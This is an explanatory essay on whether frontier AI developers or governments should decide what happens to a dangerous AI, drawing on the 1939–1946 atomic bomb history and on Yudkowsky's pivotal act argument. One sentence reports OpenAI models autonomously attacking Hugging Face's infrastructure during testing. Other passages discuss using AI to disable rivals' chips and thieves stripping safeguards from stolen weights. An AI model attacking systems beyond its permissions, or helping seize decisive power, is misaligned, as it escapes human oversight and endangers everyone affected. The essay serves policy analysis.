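# Who should decide the fate of a powerful AI: the small group that controls it, or governments

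## The question and the options

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, may come to control a system that they themselves consider dangerous. The decision about what happens to it could then fall to the few people who control it, the government whose law reaches them, or a body that several governments set up together. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described three possible outcomes to the company's staff in the week of October 13, 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* made the talk public in a second-hand account, based on two people who knew what he had said. OpenAI has not published the talk as its strategy.

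All three outcomes concern superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. One is an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that monitors the use of nuclear energy. Companies would keep developing their own models, but any model above a certain capability threshold would have to undergo international inspection, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account. Altman called another outcome the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The leading laboratories would merge, or would run their most advanced research through one organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly. That organisation would supply models to the participating nations.

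The remaining outcome is the "Eliezer plan". One developer reaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The developer becomes so rich and far ahead that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. The name refers to the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his idea of a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky had used burning GPUs to illustrate how drastic such an act would have to be, not as a plan. Altman said of this outcome, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", as quoted in The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

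Altman reportedly prefers the inspectorate and wants OpenAI to decide within a year which path to promote. He proposed an agency of this kind in 2023 with two OpenAI colleagues. He and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have since called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In July 2026, according to Infobae, Altman said on a podcast that it would be "terrible" for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, even if this brought some short-term safety.

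But Altman also told the staff that OpenAI must not fall behind competitors while everyone else worked out an agreement. The inspectorate and the merger both need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, whereas a single developer could become dominant without anyone's consent. A company that keeps racing while it waits for an agreement could therefore become that dominant developer, the outcome it calls terrible.

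### What a developer holds

A frontier model physically consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model processes information and generates responses. Producing them takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains. But the weights themselves take up little storage. Those of the top open models, which anyone may download, would fit on a portable hard drive, since they come to about one terabyte according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

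Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. That second figure is probably too low for the very largest models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K3, recommends sixty-four or more chips to run it. A hobbyist doesn't have that many, but a mid-sized company or almost any government could get them and, with a copy of the weights, run the model without paying to train it.

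The developer's other asset is its staff, who know how to retrain the model and how to train a better one. They keep that knowledge whatever the company does to the weights, and they take it with them when they change jobs.

### What can happen to a dangerous model

A developer that fears its own model can destroy it, lock it away, share it with a chosen few, release it, use it to stop rivals, or hand the decision to a government or an international body. Copying, theft and competitors' progress limit all of these options to different degrees.

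A developer could easily destroy a powerful AI, but Barnett thinks that verifying the deletion could be infeasible even if every copy were gone, so a suspicious foreign government might remain unconvinced. Deletion also wouldn't stop another developer from building a similar model, and might not delay it for long, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. Even at the threefold rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years, for a training run of the same length.

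Keeping a model inside the company is already ordinary practice. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had no plans to release a "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its best released system, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains, and did not give danger as the reason for withholding it. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. A model that the public never sees can still speed up its developer's research, so locking a model away may limit its effects much less than it seems to.

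The weights are also not very well protected. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale, and security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, which is enough against ordinary criminals but not against a capable state. Anthropic conceded in August that its defences would not stop the most sophisticated state-backed attackers and said that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted there, wants the companies to disconnect systems from outside networks and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, both of which could slow development.

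*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief who stole a model's weights could remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks, then pass the model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no publicly confirmed cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since an intelligence service that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it.

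A model may also escape on its own, without being stolen. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*).

Under restricted access, only vetted users get the model. But each new user adds employees, suppliers and passwords through which others could reach it. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms working for Anthropic exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks they had access to Claude Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, with no filter to block biological misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and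 contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights. The incident was relatively minor, but the contractors didn't need a state's resources to gain access.

"Release" can mean selling access to a model that stays on servers the company controls, or publishing the model's weights. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Selling access also leaks a model's capabilities, though more slowly, through distillation, in which a competitor collects the model's outputs in bulk and trains its own model on them. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale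 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Using the model to stop rivals is Altman's "Eliezer plan" from the viewpoint of the group that controls the model. It requires a large lead that lasts until rivals are stopped, and it is doubtful that anyone has one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open models is narrowing the gap with the United States.

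A developer can also hand the decision to a government, or a government may get involved unasked. The Information ran the headline *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. After a handover, the weights are still a terabyte of numbers that can be copied, and foreign developers are still at work. Barnett points out that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, just as a company does.

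Some of these choices are also easier to undo than others. A company that locks a model away can still delete it, share it or hand it over later, provided that nobody has stolen it. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer decide what happens to them.

### Control, ownership and the right to decide

Control is the power to decide what a system does and who may use it. Ownership is the claim that the system and its benefits belong to someone. The two go together in most businesses, but with AI models different parties can hold them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft while they run, calls the weights an AI company's primary intellectual property and also describes models running on rented chips in shared data centres. A thief who copies the weights controls that copy without owning it. A government that forbids a sale exercises control without claiming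 a share of the company, and a shareholder may have no say in what the company's model does.

Which government can forbid the sale depends on where the developer is. The host state is the country whose law and force reach the developer, and for most frontier developers that is the United States. Other countries are in a weaker position, and one that relies on foreign closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, can lose access to them through a decision it has no part in. It can fall back on open models, but *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that this may fail too if the state that produces the closed models starts to regulate which foreign open models its own firms and its allies may use.

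Legitimacy is separate from ability. It is a right to decide for others that the people affected would recognise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises a scheme by the researcher Han, which sorts arrangements for governing AI by whether the process is democratic and whether the resulting authority is binding. Han considers binding, undemocratic arrangements the most pressing problem. A company that publishes a dangerous model comes close to this, because everybody has to live with a decision it made without asking them. An elected government was chosen by its own citizens, but not by the citizens of other countries, whom the model may affect just as much.

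There is some evidence of what people affected by powerful AI would accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". In a poll cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Neither the statement nor the poll settles who should judge whether these conditions have been met.

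### Three claims about who should decide

One claim is that the small group that controls a powerful AI should act without the state, because the people who built the system understand it best and can move at once, whereas a government that hears of it may seize, leak or misuse it. For this claim to hold, the group has to have good judgement, including about its own system. Its decision also has to last, so that a model it destroys or locks away doesn't reappear elsewhere a year later. Finally, governments would have to do worse, and showing that requires evidence about both sides.

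A second claim is that governments must take part. A company that takes a step affecting everyone without the agreement of others is acting unilaterally, however good its motive, and it can't make its competitors follow suit. This claim depends on the premises that governments have the legitimacy companies lack, can bind rivals, including foreign ones, and are competent enough to understand the AI and keep it secure.

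The third claim is that once states are involved, rivalry between them will turn questions of control into contests over ownership. A state that learns of a decisive technology will want to own it, as will its rivals, and they will stop considering whether anyone should have it. This prediction assumes that states believe the technology is decisive and expect to keep control of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to study states that can race or pause, and its results depend mainly on the second assumption. If states consider losing control bad enough, a mutual pause serves their own interest.

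The claims are not strict alternatives. Somebody could hold that governments are the only legitimate deciders and also expect them to fight over the prize. Nine cases bear on all three, some of them events and some of them proposals, from the atomic scientists of 1939 to the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. Four questions make them comparable:

- Who knew? People who have not heard of a system can't take part in deciding about it, and secrecy often settles the matter before anyone argues over it.
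- Who could decide? The answer lies in passwords, contracts, law and force, and may differ from who claimed the right.
- Did the decision hold? A decision may fail because someone copies the technology, invents it independently or overrules the people who made the choice.
- How did rivals respond? They may race, steal, negotiate, or fail to notice.

If nobody has carried out a proposal, the answers to the last two questions are forecasts and deserve less weight than records of actual events.

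## The atomic bomb, 1939–1946: from scientists' secrecy to a failed plan for international ownership

In 1939, when hardly anyone in government was paying attention, a few physicists realised that uranium might be used to make a bomb. They tried to keep the knowledge among themselves, then took it to the American government, which built the bomb and used it. In 1946 governments negotiated over a plan to put the dangerous parts of the technology under international ownership, but failed to agree.

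### Secrecy among physicists

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If a splitting nucleus releases more than one neutron, and these split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction that could run a power station or destroy a city.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea to have some control over it, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts that leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, considered secrecy alien to science and suspected Szilard of wanting money.

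When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, which he considered remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if we may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

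Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who led the only team besides Columbia's that was looking for these neutrons. He said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without one, and meanwhile Fermi wrote to Paris about his fission research without mentioning secrecy. In March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked withholding it, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked *Physical Review* to delay the papers. At the end of March Szilard's group cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a team in Washington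 agreed to delay publication. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could hide such results from military experts. Only the French had yet to agree, and in early April Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

His reasons were defensible. The French team thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that industrial power would come much sooner. They needed to publish first to attract money for that work. They also doubted that everybody would honour the pact. It was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Bohr. Even a pact that everyone kept could hardly have stopped private manuscripts from reaching Germany and the Soviet Union, whose scientists already knew about fission.

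On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to their education ministry and their War Office. Weart judges that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

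Philosophers have since named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overrates it will take it, so harmful steps happen too often. Szilard's scheme needed every capable laboratory to agree, so a single refusal was enough to end it. Secrecy might have delayed others by only a few months, since anyone with good equipment could have repeated the experiment, but even a short delay mattered more than usual just before a war.

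A second attempt at secrecy succeeded a year later, after the war had changed people's minds. In June 1940, with the French army in retreat, the physicist Gregory Breit used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask the editors of scientific journals to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, promising to print them later with their original dates. Within weeks American fission research had disappeared from print. The task was easier because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal's office. No official took part. When Szilard raised secrecy with a government committee in April, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

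### Did the silence about graphite matter?

The most consequential secret of 1940 may have been how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. A working reactor would produce plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. The neutrons that fission releases move too fast to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them down without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon that industry already produced in bulk, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and came on a large scale from only one plant, in Norway. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as a cross section, the effective area it presents to a passing neutron, and measure it in barns or millibarns (thousandths of a barn).

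In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson obtained 3.0 millibarns for carbon, which was low enough. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the head of the department, came to agree with Szilard, and Fermi kept the number secret.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did a similar experiment in Heidelberg and got 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work if the value was above 7.8, so Bothe advised against graphite. Germany turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart argued that if Fermi had published his value, the Germans could have taken a different approach, conceivably changing the course of the war.

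Later research has damaged this argument. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the measurements of both sides. The experimenters let neutrons diffuse through graphite, measured how far they got (the diffusion length $L$), and derived the absorption cross section from

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume and $\sigma_s$ is the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus instead of disappearing into it. Americans and Germans alike used about 4 barns for $\sigma_s$. The right value is 4.93, so this error alone inflated everybody's absorption figures by roughly a fifth. With the correction, Bothe's graphite comes to 7.7 millibarns, of which carbon itself accounts for less than half. Impurities, chiefly boron, absorbed the rest.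 The best American graphite of 1942 comes to 4.1.

So Bothe was right about the graphite he had. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and made their graphite from it, whereas Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. The Germans learned about the impurities without Fermi's help when Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, found the boron in April 1941. The army's reviewers knew of it in February 1942 and concluded that nobody could practically make carbon any purer. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was close to the truth almost certainly by mistake, and when the measurement was repeated in 1942, the result was 4.9.

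Publication might still have helped Germany somewhat. It would have come nine months before Bothe's experiment, and a German who trusted the American figure would have suspected impurities from the start. But Germany would still have had to find the coke, and its steelmakers were already short of it.

One clue that did get out offers a rough test of how much publication would have helped Germany. On June 15, 1940, just before Breit's censorship took hold, two physicists at Berkeley published evidence for the process that turns uranium into plutonium. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), this paper showed the Germans a route to a bomb that avoided the hardest step, separating the rare form of uranium from the common one. Yet the German army's 1942 review mentioned the new element by number only in an appendix, and the discovery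 had no effect on the project's work. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme and that its physicists never worked out how a bomb would function. Given how little the Germans did with the plutonium paper, it's hard to believe that one more number would have been decisive.

Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer printed anything on fission. He inferred that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

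### Handing the matter to the state

Szilard went to the government because he needed its help. In July 1939 he calculated that uranium and graphite together could probably sustain a chain reaction, and he began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and a fellow Hungarian, Eugene Wigner, visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to plan a warning to Belgium. The plan changed to a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. It warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized.

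The letter reached Roosevelt only in October, and he appointed a committee. At its first meeting, an army officer explained at length that morale wins wars, not weapons. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps the army's budget should be cut, and the officer granted $2,000 for graphite. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Szilard, who had been the main advocate of secrecy, eventually threatened to publish. He sent *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a graphite reactor and asked the editor to hold it, while Einstein let the White House know that it would appear in print unless someone stopped it.

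In June 1940 the committee's chairman told its new technical advisers that he was dissolving their group after one meeting. His reason was that if the work failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent money on the advice of people who weren't long-standing citizens, and Szilard and Fermi weren't citizens at all.

But once the government took the project seriously, it could command resources that no physicist could. In 1941 National Carbon, the largest graphite manufacturer, told Szilard that boron-free graphite would take more research than it was willing to do. In 1942 a physicist from the project offered the company the highest priority rating in the war economy, and within a week the War Production Board commandeered its capacity, as Park and colleagues describe. The last of the graphite arrived on December 2, and Fermi started the first reactor the same day. The Manhattan Project,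 the army's programme to build the bomb, eventually cost about $2 billion and had about 125,000 workers at its peak.

The scientists started all this because they feared a German bomb. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but mistaken. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed their reason for building the bomb, but by then the army controlled the project.

That June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the War Department. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. An unannounced attack on Japan would therefore bring a limited military gain but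 start an arms race, since few countries would trust a proposal to abolish the weapon from the nation that had just used it without warning. The scientists wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

They also argued that if international control looked hopeless, the United States should delay even a demonstration of the bomb. Without proof that it worked, other countries would join the race later and more reluctantly, and the United States could use the time to extend its lead. So they saw grounds for restraint whether or not agreement was likely, though for different reasons.

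The report came too late, because the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, had already concluded on June 1 that the army should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee's scientific advisers, who included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory that designed the bomb, replied to Franck's group, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Military censors then inked out sentences in every copy of the report.

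In July Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll its scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
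| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two thirds of the academic staff whom Daniels asked took part. The result is ambiguous because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a bomb on an empty stretch of coast or a bomb on a naval base. In total, 83% chose one of the three options that put a demonstration first, while 61% chose one of the top two rows, which accepted some military use in Japan from the outset. Only 13% opposed any military use in the war, so the scientists were far from united against using the bomb.

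Szilard's petition was milder than his private views. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed the final version on July 17. Szilard had already tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman, through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes had refused to pass on his memorandum. This time he had to use the chain of command. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition went from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and then to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and held it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Groves's officers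 had meanwhile stopped the petition from circulating at the Oak Ridge plant, on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed.

A year earlier, Bohr had tried something more ambitious, and he did reach the highest level of government. In a memorandum of July 3, 1944, later published in part in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, to discuss control of the weapon before anyone used it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr had few illusions about Soviet openness, which was why he thought consultation had to start very early.

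Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, turned Bohr down that September. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), titled with the code name for the bomb, they rejected telling the world about it with a view to an international agreement and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Hardly anyone knew of this decision. Roosevelt didn't show the document to his advisers, and after his death Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, which arrived with a covering note from Churchill, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Handing the matter to a democratic state had in practice left it to fewer people than there were in the Columbia physics department.

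Stalin already knew of the project from his spies when Truman told him in passing, on July 24, 1945, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Truman said nothing about discussing its control, although the Interim Committee had suggested that he might. Bohr's proposal would therefore have revealed less than Churchill feared. It might still have failed, since Stalin could have listened and gone on building a bomb.

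The scientists gained money, industry and speed by going to the state, but they lost almost all influence over what the bomb was for. It is hard to say whether they would have decided better, though on at least one question of fact they had better judgement than Groves, the general in charge. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, while Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who advised on the programme, expected three or four. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The government had good advice from Bush and Conant but mostly set it aside, and Byrnes, who wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable, carried more weight than they did in the Interim Committee.

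But Franck and his colleagues wanted the country's highest political leaders to make the decision, with regard to public opinion at home and abroad, and never claimed the right to make it themselves. The public, however, couldn't have an opinion about the weapon because it didn't know the weapon existed.

### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out international control. To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. The resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

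The consultants judged that mining uranium and thorium, separating the explosive form of uranium and producing plutonium brought a country close to a bomb, so an international Atomic Development Authority would own and run these activities. Nations and private firms could do everything else under licence, including medical research and power generation in small reactors. They would use fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with other forms of the same element to make it hard to turn into a weapon. The Authority would spread its plants over many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no great lead and would immediately alarm everyone else.

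The consultants thought that letting nations run the plants under international inspection would fail even without hidden factories. A plant that makes fuel for power stations is most of the way to making bombs, so a country could come within reach of a weapon while obeying every rule, and its rivals would have to keep pace. Inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its material. They would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and few able people would want to spend a career policing others instead of building something. International ownership would make the inspectors' task much simpler. If no nation may mine uranium, any national uranium mine is a violation, whatever its purpose.

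Acheson's committee agreed with them. It wrote in the report's covering letter that there was "little hope" of security if nations only promised to "outlaw" atomic war and an agency had only police-like powers over them. The committee also acknowledged that the plan would end the American monopoly sooner, because the Authority would need American knowledge and eventually American plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes this as "only acceleration", since the monopoly was going to end in any case.

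Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch insisted on changing it. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN commission that a treaty needed swift and certain punishment for violators, and that no country could be allowed to veto that punishment. He argued that a law without penalties isn't a law. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, can each veto the council's decisions. Acheson considered Baruch's demand useless and harmful. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the text said about voting. The Soviet Union also depended on its veto in a body where the United States could usually count on a majority.

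Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with his own plan. Nations would sign a convention banning making, keeping and using atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. Committees would work on the exchange of scientific information and on methods of control, and the veto would not change.

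Much of the dispute was over which side had to give something up first, and each proposed an order that protected itself. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveys and give up its own programme while America kept the bomb for an unspecified period. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any system existed to check whether the Soviets were building theirs. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States shouldn't "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That month, during the negotiations, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

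On December 30 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This was a defeat, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council. Five days before the vote, the first Soviet reactor, which used graphite as its moderator, had started up in Moscow.

One explanation for the failure is the plan Baruch presented. He added penalties that Moscow was sure to reject, and he in effect let the United States decide when its own obligations would begin. He then pressed for a vote that he could win but that settled nothing. A negotiator closer to Acheson's view might at least have kept the talks on ownership.

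The other explanation is that no plan could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and wasn't going to stop it in return for a promise. The Soviet state hid ordinary economic statistics from its own citizens, so it was unlikely to let foreigners run its mines. Stimson had told Truman something similar at Potsdam in July 1945: no control body could work properly if it depended on a police state.

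The second explanation is stronger because Soviet objections went well beyond Baruch's additions. Gromyko attacked international ownership itself as interference in the Soviet economy. In June 1947, Moscow made a larger offer that accepted periodic inspection but left the plants in national hands, the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had considered unworkable. This gap would have remained even if Baruch had dropped the penalties. But the rivalry of 1946 was partly a result of American and British secrecy during the war, as Bohr had warned. Nobody can know whether talks in 1944 would have gone better.

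Allies were also rivals over ownership. In 1942, as the Manhattan Project grew, the Americans cut the exchange of information with Britain, although British scientists had been instrumental in getting them to start the project. Churchill got the exchange restored in 1943, and his 1944 agreement with Roosevelt promised full collaboration after the war until both sides agreed to end it. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made the US government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and stopped nearly all sharing of information, including with Britain. Congress had passed the act without knowing of the promise to Britain, which then built its own bomb.

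### How far the comparison with AI goes

The events of 1939 to 1946 resemble the situation of frontier developers. A small group understood the danger before any government did, and disagreed about how seriously to take it. One team's refusal was enough to defeat a voluntary agreement. Fear of a rival led people to build something they would have preferred nobody to have, and that fear was stronger than the evidence justified. Current proposals for AI are also similar to the alternatives considered in 1946. Altman's inspectorate is close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants rejected, and his merger of laboratories is closer to the Authority they proposed.

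But frontier AI developers depend less on the state than the atomic physicists did. Szilard had to borrow $2,000 to rent radium for his first experiment, and when he asked a large carbon company to lend him some graphite, its research director said he couldn't gamble with the shareholders' money. No private group could have paid for the Manhattan Project, so the physicists needed the state and lost control to it almost automatically. Frontier developers raise billions from investors and can finish a dangerous system before any official asks about it, so they bargain with governments from a much stronger position than Szilard did. But their investors expect a return, which gives the developers a reason to continue that Szilard, a refugee with no salary, didn't have.

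An even bigger difference is that AI can be copied. By 1945 physicists in several countries knew the principles of the bomb, but a country that stole the full design still had to produce kilograms of plutonium or separated uranium in enormous plants, so a plan to control mines and factories made sense. But whoever steals a model's weights has the finished product. Specialised chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium ore, and an international authority could track them. However, running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

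In 1946, most of the civilian value of atomic energy was still in the future. No nuclear power station existed, so a country that joined the Authority would have given up an industry it didn't yet have. AI is already in commercial use, and governments would be asking firms and citizens to give up something they rely on. The safe uses of AI are also much harder to separate from the dangerous ones. The consultants hoped to make nuclear fuel safe for civilian use by denaturing it, which turned out to work poorly for plutonium. With AI, the same model weights can find software flaws for people who want to repair them and for people who want to exploit them.

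Agreement on AI is easier in one respect than agreement on the bomb was. An American bomb in storage didn't threaten Americans unless somebody set it off, so keeping it looked like the cautious choice for the country in the lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race carries a danger earlier arms races lacked, namely that humanity could lose control of the technology altogether, whichever country builds it. A government that believed this would have a reason to accept limits on its own programme even if it distrusted its rivals as much as Truman distrusted Stalin.

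## The pivotal act proposal: one developer stops all the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky long expected governments to do too little about AI, too late. If he was right, someone else would have to stop the most dangerous projects, and the only candidate would be a developer that was ahead of the others and more careful. This is the reasoning behind the pivotal act, and it is the best available argument for a small group acting without the state.

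### The argument

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do roughly any mental work that humans do, will kill everyone. Several entries together make up the argument for a pivotal act, although Yudkowsky assumes the part about governments more than he argues for it:

1. Several developers will become able to destroy the world with AI within a short time of each other. Yudkowsky guessed that five others would reach this point within two years of the first.
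2. At least one of them will be careless. His example was Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.
3. Nobody will stop the careless one by ordinary means. If the leading developers all hold back, they only gain time, because chips and algorithms keep improving and weaker actors catch up. Governments would have to halt progress in both across the whole Earth, and they won't do so in time.
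4. A weak AI can't stop the careless developer either.
5. Therefore the first careful developer has to use a powerful AI to prevent all the others from building a catastrophic one.

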